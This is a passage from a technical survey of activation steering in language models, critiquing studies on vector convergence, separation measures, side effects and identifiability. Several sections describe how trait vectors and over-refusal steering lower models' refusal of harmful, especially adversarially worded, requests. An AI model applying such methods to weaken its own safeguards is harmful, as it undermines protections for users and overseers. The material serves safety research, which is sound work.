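The theorem holds the concept examples fixed, so it leaves out the noise from choosing them. In the invented example, keeping 32 harmful prompts and adding unlimited harmless ones would raise the cosine similarity only from 0.84 to 0.91. Wenkmann and Garreau also found that the vectors became more stable as the number of concept examples grew. They warn that a larger set can still represent the intended concept poorly, which is again the problem of confounds.

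A stable vector doesn't guarantee stable decisions. Researchers often use concept activation vectors to calculate the share of inputs for which a concept pushes a classifier towards a given answer. In most of the experiments, this share kept varying between samples even as the vectors stabilized, apparently because the concept's effect on some inputs was close to zero and kept changing sign. Methods that steer only when a similarity passes a threshold could have the same problem with borderline prompts.

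### How quickly real steering vectors settle

Braun measured how steering vectors converge as pairs are added, using Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 multiple-choice datasets. For each dataset, Braun computed a reference vector from 500 pairs, then drew 25 random subsets of each size, from 15 to 150 pairs, and compared the vector from each subset with the reference. For most datasets, the cosine similarity exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150.

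The subsets came from the same 500 pairs as the reference, so their similarity to it is slightly higher than their similarity to $\Delta$. By the formula, a measured similarity of 0.90 with 100 pairs corresponds to about 0.87 with $\Delta$. Researchers can avoid the overlap by splitting their pairs into two halves and computing a vector from each. If the cosine similarity between the two vectors is $c$, the vector from all the pairs has a similarity of about $\sqrt{2c/(1+c)}$ with $\Delta$, so a similarity of 0.7 between the halves implies about 0.91.

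Some datasets converged much faster than others. The differences within individual pairs were about twice as long as the steering vector in the datasets that were easiest to steer, and more than four times as long in the hardest. The vector is shorter because differences that point in different directions partly cancel. If a typical difference is $R$ times as long as the vector, the paired formula becomes

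$$\cos(\hat v, \Delta) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (R^2-1)/n}}.$$

Reaching 0.95 then takes about 28 pairs when $R$ is 2 and about 139 when $R$ is 4, which fits the measured curves. $R$ also determines how well the pairs agree, since the average cosine similarity between a pair's difference and the vector is roughly $1/R$. Braun's finding that datasets with more consistent differences converge faster therefore follows almost directly from the arithmetic. For refusal, 32 prompts may be plenty, since the directions that Joad and colleagues computed from sets of that size usually matched others of the same kind at above 0.95.

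Fast convergence doesn't show that a vector captures only the intended behaviour. When Braun put instructions to show or avoid the behaviour in the prompts and left out the answer letter, ten pairs were enough to pass 0.95 in most datasets, but these vectors steered no better than the others. An instruction that recurs across the pairs adds nearly the same difference to each, so the vector settles quickly whether or not that difference belongs to the behaviour.

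More data doesn't make different designs converge on the same $\Delta$ either. Braun and colleagues report that with 5 to 30 samples, variation among vectors from the same prompt type hides the differences between types. With 200 to 500 samples, vectors from the same type have cosine similarities above 0.99, but vectors from different types remain far apart.

### Does separation predict successful steering?

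Braun also tested whether two measures of the training activations could predict how well a vector will work. The first was the agreement between pair differences, and the second was $d'$, the gap between the two sides' means along the steering vector, divided by their typical standard deviation. Both correlated significantly with the average effect on the answers, a ranking of how steerable the datasets were, and the share of questions on which steering backfired.

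Vector length explains some of this. When the activation differences from each pair point in similar directions, they average to a longer vector, which changes the model's activations more at the same steering strength. Consistent datasets would therefore show larger average effects even if their directions were no better. The result for backfiring questions is better evidence that the directions themselves improve, because length mostly changes the size of an effect rather than its sign.

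Braun repeated the separation test with directions from two trained classifiers and again found that steerable datasets were better separated. The classifiers also separated the two sides almost completely in datasets that were hard to steer. This is expected, because with 1,000 activations in 4,096 dimensions, a classifier can nearly always find a direction that divides them perfectly, whatever the labels.

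Braun concludes that unreliable steering comes mainly from how the model represents a behaviour, and that better training data probably can't fix it. The evidence about training data is limited because all seven prompt types used the same underlying questions, so a flaw in how those questions express the behaviour would affect every vector.

A newer study extends the finding to more models. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested six Qwen, Gemma and Llama models on 38 multiple-choice datasets about personas, truthfulness and safety. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

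$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\lVert\hat v\rVert^2}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_+)+\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_-)}.$$

Its correlation with steerability, as Tan and colleagues define it, was 0.76 overall and ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 in the individual models. It was still 0.74 after they controlled for either the dataset or the layer. They did not rescale the vectors, so their length may again explain part of the correlation.

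To find out why the ratio works, Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activations with a known concept direction. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the estimated vector matched that direction. The sampling formula predicts a strong link here. With $n$ texts on each side, it reduces to

$$\cos(\hat v, \Delta) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 1/(n\,\mathrm{SNR})}},$$

if the ratio uses the true difference $\Delta$. Every artificial dataset had 400 pairs, so the ratio was the main thing that could vary.

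These artificial datasets also had no confounds, because every feature other than the concept had the same distribution on both sides, so noise was the only possible source of error. In real data, a large confound raises the signal-to-noise ratio while pulling the vector away from the concept. A high ratio therefore suggests that the vector is repeatable, but it suggests that the vector is correct only if the pairs differ in nothing but the concept.

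### Fifty behaviours in open-ended answers

Bas and Novak (2025) got a different result in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, deception, punctuation habits, stock characters such as pirates, and public figures. For each behaviour, they used five prompts that elicit it and five that elicit its opposite or something neutral. They combined each prompt with 20 questions, giving 200 examples. GPT-4.1 scored the steered answers from 0 to 100 for the trait, coherence and relevance.

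The separation between positive and negative examples had a correlation of −0.045 with the average trait score. With only 50 behaviours, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.33 to 0.24. This range is consistent with a weak relationship, but not with one as strong as 0.76.

Bas and Novak found that more examples helped. Vectors from small datasets got their best trait scores at low steering strengths, while scores for vectors from larger datasets kept improving at higher strengths. They suggest that about ten examples are enough to find the direction, and that 100 or more reduce the noise enough to allow stronger steering. The curves they plot are for a single behaviour, a vegan persona.

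The sampling formula accounts for this pattern. Noise adds length to a vector, so small samples tend to produce longer vectors. In the invented example, the expected length is about 6.3 with 8 prompts per side and 4.0 with 128, and noise makes up 63% of the 8-prompt vector's squared length. At the same strength setting, the small-sample vector pushes the activations further and mostly in irrelevant directions. Bas and Novak observed that the raw difference between the two sides shrank as they added examples. Part of the change in the best strength may therefore come from length alone, which they could check by rescaling the vectors to the same length.

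### Do the results conflict?

The studies use the word "separation" for different quantities and compare it with different outcomes.

| Study | Separation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Braun | Gap between means relative to the spread along the vector | Change in preference between two given answers |
| Bhattarai and Alhanai | Squared gap relative to the total variance | Change in preference between two given answers |
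| Bas and Novak | Raw difference between positive and negative examples | Trait score of open-ended answers |

The raw gap between the means doesn't account for how much the activations vary. If the means are 4 units apart, the contrast is clear when the activations vary by 1 unit along that line and very unclear when they vary by 10. Bhattarai and Alhanai tested the squared gap alone on the persona datasets, and the full ratio was the better predictor in five of the six models. It is also unclear what Bas and Novak measured, because they describe it once as a distance between activations and once as a difference in trait scores. If they used trait scores, their result has no bearing on the geometry of the activations.

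They also use a different outcome, a trait score, which measures how strongly an answer shows the behaviour rather than how much steering changed it. Llama is probably agreeable without steering, so even a useless vector for agreeableness could score well. Strong steering also damages open-ended answers. Average coherence was 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting, and trait scores rose and then fell as steering strength increased. A longer vector starts to damage answers at a lower strength setting, which could hide any benefit of a larger gap.

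Some of the disagreement may still be real. Steering scored 90.8 on personality traits, slightly above the 87.9 for prompting the same model, but it scored 51.4 on public figures, where prompting scored 89.1. Bas and Novak argue that a vector can shift a disposition but can't supply knowledge, such as the facts of Marie Curie's life. Texts written as Marie Curie could be very easy to tell apart from other texts and still not produce a vector that makes the model write like her. A multiple-choice test would miss this problem because it supplies the answers. Similarly, the refusal vector of Panickssery and colleagues worked on multiple-choice questions but barely changed free-form answers.

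So the studies don't directly contradict each other, but neither positive result shows that separation predicts success in open-ended writing. A fair test would be to calculate $d'$ for the 50 behaviours, give every vector the same length and measure the change from the unsteered model.

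## How do unintended components affect generalisation and cause side effects?

Steering adds the same vector, including any unintended components, to every input. If the vector is $v \approx \sum_j \Delta_j d_j$ and the feature directions $d_j$ are perpendicular, adding $\alpha v$ changes the amount of feature $j$ by $\alpha\Delta_j$, whether or not the input resembles the contrast pairs. An unintended component may have no visible effect on texts like those pairs but still change the model's behaviour on other inputs.

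Suppose a model refuses whenever its refusal feature exceeds 5, and a steering vector meant to make the model more optimistic also lowers that feature by 1.

| Request | Refusal feature before | Refusal feature after | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 0.5 | −0.5 | Still answers |
| Plain harmful request | 8.0 | 7.0 | Still refuses |
| Harmful request in adversarial wording | 5.5 | 4.5 | Now answers |
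| Harmless request that sounds alarming | 5.2 | 4.2 | Now answers |

The vector changes the response only where the model was close to undecided. A test on ordinary questions and plainly harmful requests would find no side effect, because both are far from the threshold for refusing. If the vector raised the refusal feature instead, it would cause over-refusal, which Joad and colleagues found increases with steering strength. Inputs also start at different distances from the threshold, which may explain some of the variation between inputs that Tan and colleagues reported.

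A vector can also fail on new inputs because its original success came from a confound. This happened with Yuan and Vlachos's vector, which mainly pushed the model towards one label.

### Unrelated traits that change refusal

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li and colleagues tested vectors for nine traits with no obvious link to refusal, including sycophancy, openness, a survival instinct and opposition to LGBTQ rights. They built the vectors from multiple-choice pairs that differ only in the final answer letter. They steered six chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and measured how many of 100 harmful requests each model answered, in plain form and in two kinds of adversarial wording.

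On plain requests, steering usually changed the share of harmful answers by less than 15 percentage points. With adversarial wording, some vectors raised that share by up to 57 points and others lowered it by up to 50. This would fit the threshold example if adversarial wording brings requests closer to the point where the model stops refusing. Reversing a vector's sign roughly reversed its effect.

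The side effect of steering towards a trait was hard to predict from the trait's name. Steering towards sycophancy or openness generally made the models answer more harmful requests, as one might expect of a more agreeable model, but steering towards coordinating with other AIs made them answer fewer. Each answer letter stands for a whole option, so the vector can include any difference that tends to separate the two options, such as whether they agree or object.

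Cosine similarity with the refusal direction was a better predictor. Li and colleagues computed that direction using Arditi and colleagues' method. For each trait, they measured how fast the share of harmful answers changed with steering strength, then fitted a line relating this rate to the vector's cosine similarity. Vectors that pointed away from refusal made the models answer harmful requests more often. In the table, $R^2$ is the share of the variation that the line explains, and the last column shows how much the side effect shrank on average when the researchers removed the vectors' refusal component.

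| Model | $R^2$, plain requests | $R^2$, adversarial wording A | $R^2$, adversarial wording B | Reduction after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.88 | 11% |
| Llama 7B | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 25% |
| Gemma 7B | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 15% |
| Qwen 7B | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 20% |
| Qwen 14B | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 20% |
| Qwen 32B | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 19% |

The main analysis uses wording A, where the similarity explains at least 85% of the variation in every model except Qwen 3B. Steering changed Qwen 3B's rate of harmful answers by only 1.4 points on average in this condition, so there was almost no variation to explain.

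A more serious limitation is that each line is fitted to nine vectors whose similarities fall into two groups, one for vectors that point towards refusal and one for vectors that point away from it. A line through two separate groups can fit well even if similarity is a poor predictor of differences within each group. The evidence is therefore stronger for the direction of the side effect than for its size.

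The fitted line was steeper in the larger Qwen models, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that larger models are more sensitive to overlap with refusal. But cosine similarity ignores length, and a longer vector would also produce a steeper line, so some of the apparent sensitivity may come from stronger steering. In a follow-up, *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) used half the steering strength for Qwen 14B because its activations are larger at the layer they steered.

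Steering also changed how often the Qwen models refused harmless requests. The self-awareness vector reduced these refusals, while the vector for opposing LGBTQ rights sharply increased them. General ability changed much less. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, never changed by more than 4 points, although Llama lost up to 8.5 points on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. A researcher who tested only general ability could easily have missed the change in refusals.

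### Removing the refusal component

Li and colleagues removed the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction, but most of the side effect remained. For Qwen 14B under wording A, the average change in harmful answers fell only from 20.6 to 17.4 points.

The known refusal component predicts the side effect well but causes little of it. The researchers suggest that refusal involves several directions, so removing one leaves the others in place, and that later layers may recreate some of the refusal component. If this component tends to occur together with others that affect refusal, its size will predict their combined effect.

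Li and colleagues did not measure whether the edited vectors still produced their intended traits. Li and Kasneci measured this for three of the more steerable traits: corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness. They used optimisation to learn which direction to remove, instead of removing the standard refusal direction. They optimised for a direction whose removal would make the steered model refuse harmful requests again, keep its output on trait-related prompts close to what the original vector produced, and avoid increasing over-refusal.

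The table gives the average share of harmful requests that each model answered, over seven test conditions that mostly used adversarial wording.

| Condition | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original trait vectors | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Standard refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

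Li and Kasneci report that the edited vectors kept their intended effect and that over-refusal changed little. They conclude that a trait vector contains a separable component that damages safety and contributes little to the trait.

However, with the edited vectors, both Qwen models answered fewer harmful requests than they did without steering. Removing a harmful component should at most restore the unsteered rate, so the edited vectors probably also push towards refusal. The optimisation rewarded refusal, and removing a learned direction can add a push towards it even if the original vector had no refusal component. Suppose a vector (3, 0) has 3 units of the trait and none of refusal. Removing the direction (0.6, −0.8) leaves (1.92, 1.44), which has less of the trait and now pushes towards refusal. The results show that researchers can make a trait vector safer, but they are weaker evidence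 that the original vector contained a distinct unsafe component.

Some loss of refusal doesn't depend on what the vector represents. *The Rogue Scalpel* reports that steering in a random direction can raise the rate of harmful answers from 0% to between 1% and 13%. Studies of side effects should therefore compare their vectors with random ones of the same length. But general disruption from steering would not easily explain Li and colleagues' results, since some of their vectors made models refuse harmful requests more often.

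### Side effects among 67 behaviours

A vector might also change behaviours other than refusal by accident. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected all the others in two Gemma 3 models and Qwen2.5-7B. The behaviours included asking clarifying questions, showing empathy, making small code changes and refusing borderline requests.

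For each behaviour, they wrote about 50 pairs of prompts, one version expressing the behaviour and the other suppressing it. Both versions used the same template. The vector was the difference of means at the last token, rescaled to length 1. They counted a vector as valid only if it reliably changed its target behaviour in the intended direction. Depending on the model, 47 to 52 of the vectors did.

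They tested the vectors on separate prompts covering six situations, such as coding, emotional support and borderline-harmful requests. A behaviour can appear only when a prompt gives it an opportunity, so the prompts had to make the behaviour possible without asking for it. Each set of test prompts also had to pass two checks in a trial run:

- Steering a behaviour had to change that behaviour's own score.
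- This change had to be at least 1.5 times the largest side effect.

The second check excludes prompts on which everything seems to change together. Because side effects on these prompts are large compared with the intended effect, the check may make side effects look smaller than they are in ordinary use.

A language model scored the steered answers for every behaviour, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. Between 33% and 50% of the tested combinations showed a significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 for each steered behaviour. The median change was 0.20 to 0.25 points, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. The scores may be less reliable for some behaviours than others, because a human rater agreed closely with the model's ranking on only four of the 15 behaviours checked.

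About 64% of the variation lay along a single axis from terse to elaborate answers. Initiative, examples and step-by-step teaching tended to increase together, while minimal answers and punchy writing decreased. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards clear explanations of policy raised initiative by 1.09 points, a much larger side effect than most.

A confound in the pairs could produce this pattern. Prompts for examples, thoroughness or teaching tend to call for more text than their opposites, so many of the vectors may share a component for elaboration. But a shared component can't be the whole explanation, because the cosine similarity between two vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in their side effects, even with the best of several adjustments.

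Side effects were also often asymmetric. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. Cosine similarity can't predict this asymmetry because it is the same in both directions.

If a steering vector is a sum of feature directions, two vectors can have a cosine similarity of 0 and still affect each other's target behaviour. Suppose that thoroughness and uncertainty are perpendicular features, given by the first and second coordinates. The thoroughness vector would be (1, 0.5) if the thorough texts in its pairs also mention more uncertainty, and the uncertainty vector would be (−0.5, 1) if the texts that disclose uncertainty tend to be less thorough. These two vectors are perpendicular,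 but adding the first increases expressed uncertainty and adding the second reduces thoroughness.

### Can cosine similarity predict a change in refusal?

Ong and colleagues also found that a vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction did not predict its effect on refusal. The correlation was slightly negative in all three models, and the confidence intervals ruled out a positive correlation above about 0.2. This seems to contradict the strong relationship that Li and colleagues reported.

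Li and colleagues counted answers to harmful requests, while Ong and colleagues scored how strongly answers declined, redirected or added warnings. Ong and colleagues averaged their scores over six situations, only one of which involved borderline harm, and a refusal component may have no effect when a user asks for help with code. The traits, models and refusal directions also differed, so the relationship may hold for some sets of vectors but not others. Either way, a low similarity isn't good evidence that a vector is safe, since removing the refusal component left most of the side effect in the other study.

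To do better than cosine similarity, Ong and colleagues used two things they could learn from unsteered text. One was a linear probe for each behaviour. The other was a matrix $W$ that estimates how a change at the steering layer will look a few layers later. With $v_i$ for the steering vector of behaviour $i$ and $r_j$ for the probe of behaviour $j$, the predicted side effect is

$$\hat M_{ij} = (W v_i)\cdot r_j.$$

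This forecast can give different answers for the effect of $i$ on $j$ and of $j$ on $i$. Among the largest tenth of predicted effects, it got the sign right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. Ordinary cosine similarity got 66% to 75% right under the same rule, so the forecast's gain over it was small and could be chance. The forecast was better at ranking behaviours by their side effects, with an average rank correlation of 0.27 to 0.39, against 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity. It also works for behaviours that have no valid steering vector.

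Neither method is accurate enough to replace testing. The largest tenth of the predicted effects included only about a fifth of the largest measured effects. The size of a side effect depended mostly on which behaviour was affected, so a researcher could do better than the forecast by checking the behaviours that steering usually disturbs.

### From harmful refusals to over-refusals

Generalisation within refusal raises a similar problem. A researcher who wants to reduce over-refusal might use a vector from harmful and harmless prompts, hoping that over-refusal and the refusal of harmful prompts share a direction. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B with tasks such as translation and sentiment analysis. The over-refused prompts asked for a harmless task on sensitive text, such as judging the sentiment of a question about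 killing.

Researchers computed two refusal directions for a model, one from harmful prompts it refused and one from harmless prompts it refused. For each, they took the average activation and subtracted the average on harmless prompts the model answered. Ablating the harmful-refusal direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%. The model already answered all the ordinary harmless requests, so that group couldn't show whether the direction also controlled over-refusal.

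In activation space, the over-refused prompts were close to other prompts for the same task and not to the refused harmful ones. An over-refused translation request, for example, was near the translation requests that the model answered. The vectors from answered to over-refused prompts were short and differed between tasks. Their average had a cosine similarity of 0.41 with the harmful-refusal direction at one of the layers where that direction best separated the prompts.

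In another comparison, the researchers tested how ablation and a method that steers each task separately affected both kinds of refusal.

| Method | Over-refusal | Refusal of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Ablating the harmful-refusal direction | 55% to 25% | 65% to 20% |
| Steering each task separately | 55% to 0% | 65% to 30% |

The direction transferred imperfectly to over-refusal. Ablating it removed more than half of the over-refusals and an even larger share of the correct refusals, as one would expect if the two kinds of refusal share some components and the vector also contains others specific to harmful requests. Steering each task separately worked better on over-refusal, but still cut the rate of correct refusals by more than half.

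The claim that over-refusal varies by task has weaker support. The original dataset contained only 48 over-refusals, 20 from sentiment analysis and 28 from translation. Directions computed from so few prompts are noisy, and noise alone would make them look more different. The prompts for each task also share an instruction, which helps explain why the activations group by task.

Maskey and colleagues later expanded the dataset to twelve tasks and 233 over-refusals. In Llama, a single direction captured 47% of the variation among the tasks' over-refusal directions and 80% among their harmful-refusal directions. The gap was much smaller in Qwen2.5-7B (75% and 79%) and Gemma-3-4B (67% and 74%). In Gemma, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.90, so a vector for one might transfer well to the other.

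That figure is far above the 0.12 that Joad and colleagues found in an older Gemma model when they compared directions from refused harmful and refused harmless prompts. The prompts may explain much of the difference, because the over-refused prompts here contain alarming text, while many of the harmless prompts in the earlier comparison may have been unclear. Transfer probably depends on both whether and why the model refuses.

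### Adding a constraint to the contrast

Another way to protect correct refusals is to include them in the contrast. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) built vectors to reduce over-refusal, with and without correct refusals in the contrast. In both versions, the positive side contained complying answers to ordinary requests and to harmless requests that sound alarming, and the negative side contained refusals of those alarming-sounding requests. The constrained version also included refusals of harmful requests on the positive side, so that the vector would point towards refusing harmful requests and complying with the rest.

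Both versions had almost the same effects with the difference of means. The table shows percentage-point changes from the unsteered model, first without the constraint and then with it. A lower safety score means the model gave more harmful answers.

| Model | Alarming but harmless requests answered | Safety on plain harmful requests | Safety on adversarial requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | +9 / +8 | −3 / −4 | −28 / −28 |
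| Qwen 7B | +11 / +10 | −2 / −2 | −17 / −16 |
| Llama 3B | +30 / +32 | −5 / −8 | −9 / −15 |
| Gemma 2B | +18 / +18 | +4 / +4 | −16 / −16 |

The additive formula suggests why the constraint did so little. Suppose that each kind of example makes up an equal share of its side.

| Property | Gap without the constraint | Gap with the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | −1.00 | −0.67 |
| Alarming content | −0.50 | −0.33 |
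| Harmfulness | 0.00 | +0.33 |

The constrained vector still points away from refusal, but its refusal component is smaller, which a higher steering strength can offset. Like any fixed vector, it shifts the model's activations equally for every request, harmful or not. Both versions also point away from alarming content, which could make a model treat harmful requests as less serious.

Goyal and Daumé also tested partial orthogonalisation, which removes part of the overlap between an over-refusal direction and a direction for refusing harmful requests, then ablates what remains of the over-refusal direction. In all four models, this reduced safety on adversarial requests by less than the constrained difference of means did, but still by 9 to 25 points.

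The adversarial requests had activations close to those of harmless ones. Goyal and Daumé argue that steering the model to comply with harmless requests therefore also affects these disguised requests. They chose the steering strength and position to keep compliance low on plain harmful requests, without considering adversarial ones, so the good results on requests similar to the plain ones partly reflect that choice.

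Steering models to rely on a supplied document rather than their own memory produced the same pattern. The models followed updated information better and could still answer from memory when they had no document, but irrelevant or misleading text influenced them more.

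## How can one test what a vector carries, and build better pairs?

Successful steering may not be enough to show what a vector represents. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that for any steering vector, infinitely many vectors pointing in other directions change the model's output in the same way.

### Can behaviour identify a vector?

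Their argument uses a linear approximation. Let $o$ be the logits, the raw scores a model gives to every possible next token. For a small push at one layer,

$$o(x, v, \alpha) \approx o(x, 0, 0) + \alpha J(x)\,v,$$

where $x$ is the prompt and the matrix $J(x)$, called the Jacobian, records how much each logit changes with each entry of the activation. If some direction $v_0$ satisfies $J(x)\,v_0 = 0$, then $v + v_0$ has the same effect as $v$. Suppose that activations have two entries and the later layers ignore the second. The vectors (3, 0) and (3, 4) then steer identically, although their cosine similarity is only 0.6.

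The algebra is correct, but it requires a direction that has no effect on the later layers for any prompt. A direction that has no effect when the prompt is a cooking question may still have one when the prompt is a borderline request. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate the number of such directions from how activations vary across 200 prompts, and find that Llama-3.1-8B noticeably uses only about 60 of its 4,096 dimensions. But with one activation per prompt, 200 prompts can vary in at most 199 dimensions, so a low number was guaranteed. Steering along a direction in which activations rarely vary can also have a large effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not verify the link between their estimate and the Jacobian.

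Their experiments cover five traits, including formality and truthfulness, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. They added a random perpendicular vector of length 1 to each steering vector and used classifiers to score the answers produced with the original and altered versions. The average difference in scores was 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, below the 0.2 that they treat as negligible. But they computed the steering vectors as ordinary mean differences, which can be much longer than 1. If a vector had length 10, the altered version would have a cosine similarity of 0.995 with the original, and the test would show only that small errors in the vector have little effect.

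Venkatesh and Kurapath also added perpendicular vectors of the same length to the steering vector and measured how much further the logits changed. This extra change was 85% to 105% as large as the effect of steering in Qwen and 54% to 84% as large in Llama, so the later layers do not ignore these directions. They emphasise that replacing the steering vector with a random one changed the logits even more. Geometry alone predicts this, because a random vector of the same length is about 1.41 times as far from the original as the altered vector is. The change from adding a perpendicular vector should therefore be about 0.71 times the change from substituting a random one, and in Qwen it was 0.67 to 0.73 times.

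Their comparison of extraction methods is more convincing. Vectors from the difference of means and from principal component analysis had cosine similarities between −0.54 and 0.32, yet the classifier scores never differed by more than 0.27 standard deviations. This suggests that vectors pointing in different directions can have similar effects, as do the refusal vectors that work through shared circuits despite low cosine similarity. However, two vectors will also score alike if neither has much effect, so each needs to be compared with the unsteered model too.

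In a test with three sets of prompts, adding a perpendicular vector had an effect of up to about 0.7 standard deviations on truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to more variable classifier scores, but dividing a given difference by a larger standard deviation gives a smaller effect.

They conclude that behaviour alone does not justify saying that a vector represents a concept. That is true of any single behaviour, but vectors that match on one behaviour can differ on another. The harmfulness and refusal directions both make a model refuse, but in the reply inversion test of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, only the harmfulness direction generally changed the model's answer about harm. A component that affects no output on any prompt can't cause side effects, so it matters mainly when a researcher uses the vector as a detector. Measuring activations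 along (3, 4) picks up the second entry even if that entry has no visible effect in steering.

Several tests can narrow down what a vector carries, and each leaves something open.

| Test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors of equal length | The effect needs this direction, not just any push | Which concept causes the effect |
| A vector for a rival concept, built the same way | The effect is specific to the named concept | Confounds that the rival vector lacks |
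| Held-out prompts that cross the concept with a confound | Which of the two the vector tracks | Whether the vector causes behaviour through it |
| A task where the two predict opposite answers | Which of the two changes the model's answer | Small amounts of the weaker one |
| Removing the suspected confound | Whether the effect depends on it | Overlap between the confound and the concept |
| Sparse autoencoder features | Components that nobody suspected | How much each contributes to behaviour |

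### Random vectors and rival concepts

A vector can pass the random-vector test and still carry a concept other than the intended one. Yuan and Vlachos built a vector to help a model recognise contradictions, and it passed the test because random and perpendicular vectors of equal length did not change the answers. Yet it mostly carried the label "contradiction". A vector built from randomly shuffled successes and failures also flipped the answers, so shuffling is not a neutral control. Shuffling should leave only a small difference between the two sides, but rescaling that difference to length 1 magnifies any remaining imbalance, which here was probably in the labels.

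Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, used a vector for a rival concept as the control. They built one vector for Kantian deontology, in which an act is right if it follows the right kind of rule, and another for act utilitarianism, in which rightness depends on how much welfare results. They derived each vector from the difference between an instruction to apply the framework and a neutral instruction to give a decision with reasons. They then steered three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on moral dilemmas and scored every answer from 0 to 1 for both frameworks.

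If each vector carried its own framework, the Kantian score should be higher with the Kantian vector than with the utilitarian one, and the utilitarian score should be higher with the utilitarian vector. The researchers treated an average difference below 1/12 as too small to be useful, and every method and strength in the main experiment fell below that threshold. Asking for a framework in the prompt moved the two scores apart by 0.75 to 1 point. The researchers could also compare the answers without scoring them. At the lower strength, between a fifth and more than half of the vector pairs produced the same answer word for word. In Llama and OLMo, nearly all of these answers differed from the unsteered one, so both vectors had changed the answer in the same way. In Qwen, most of them matched the unsteered answer.

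The part that distinguished the frameworks made up only 5% to 8% of each vector's squared length, which implies a cosine similarity of about 0.84 to 0.90 between the two vectors. The shared part resembled the effect of a general instruction to apply some ethical framework, because the neutral instruction asked for no framework. Vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone shared less, and at twice their natural length they did separate in all three models.

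Contrasting the two frameworks directly cancels the general request, but the remaining signal is weak. At its natural length, that direction recovered about a tenth of the effect of prompting, no more than a random vector did. Stronger steering recovered a quarter to four tenths before answer quality fell too far. The main experiment used eight dilemmas, and the result held on 24 more. For refusal, a suitable comparison would be with the vectors that Xu and Sun's method would give for other reasons to decline, such as unclear requests. If all of them raised refusal equally but changed the stated reason, their shared part would represent refusal and the remainder would represent the reason.

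### A crossed design for harmfulness and refusal

Suppose a researcher has taken a model's activations on harmful prompts it refused and subtracted its activations on harmless prompts it accepted. To find out what the resulting vector contains, the researcher collects new prompts in all four combinations of harmfulness and refusal, with similar topics in each group, and measures how far each group's activations lie along the vector. The predictions below use invented numbers, with accepted harmless prompts set to 0.

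| | Vector carries refusal | Vector carries harmfulness | Equal parts of both | Only refusal caused by harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused harmful | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Accepted harmful | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Refused harmless | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Accepted harmless | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Refusal effect** | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| **Harmfulness effect** | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| **Interaction** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

All four explanations predict the same gap between refused harmful and accepted harmless prompts, so the original contrast can't tell them apart. Writing $m$ for a group's average, with the same subscripts as before and $NR$ for refused harmless prompts, the refusal effect is

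$$\tfrac12\big[(m_{HR} - m_{HA}) + (m_{NR} - m_{NA})\big],$$

and the harmfulness effect is

$$\tfrac12\big[(m_{HR} - m_{NR}) + (m_{HA} - m_{NA})\big].$$

The last two columns have the same values for both effects and differ only in the interaction, $(m_{HR} - m_{HA}) - (m_{NR} - m_{NA})$, which measures how much larger a difference refusal makes on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. If scores within a group have a standard deviation of 2, then 50 prompts per group give a standard error of about 0.28 for each effect and 0.57 for the interaction. Measuring the interaction as precisely as the effects takes four times as many prompts.

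Real groups will not be this clean, because models tend to accept the milder harmful requests and refuse the more alarming harmless ones. Suppose the vector carries only harmfulness, but the accepted harmful requests score 2.5 instead of 4 and the refused harmless ones score 0.5 instead of 0. The refusal effect is then 1, not 0, and the harmfulness effect is 3. The researcher should therefore compare the sizes of the effects instead of checking whether each is zero, and ideally match the groups on harmfulness ratings from people. Measuring at both the last token of the request and the last token of the template also makes sense, since the same prompts can group differently at the two positions.

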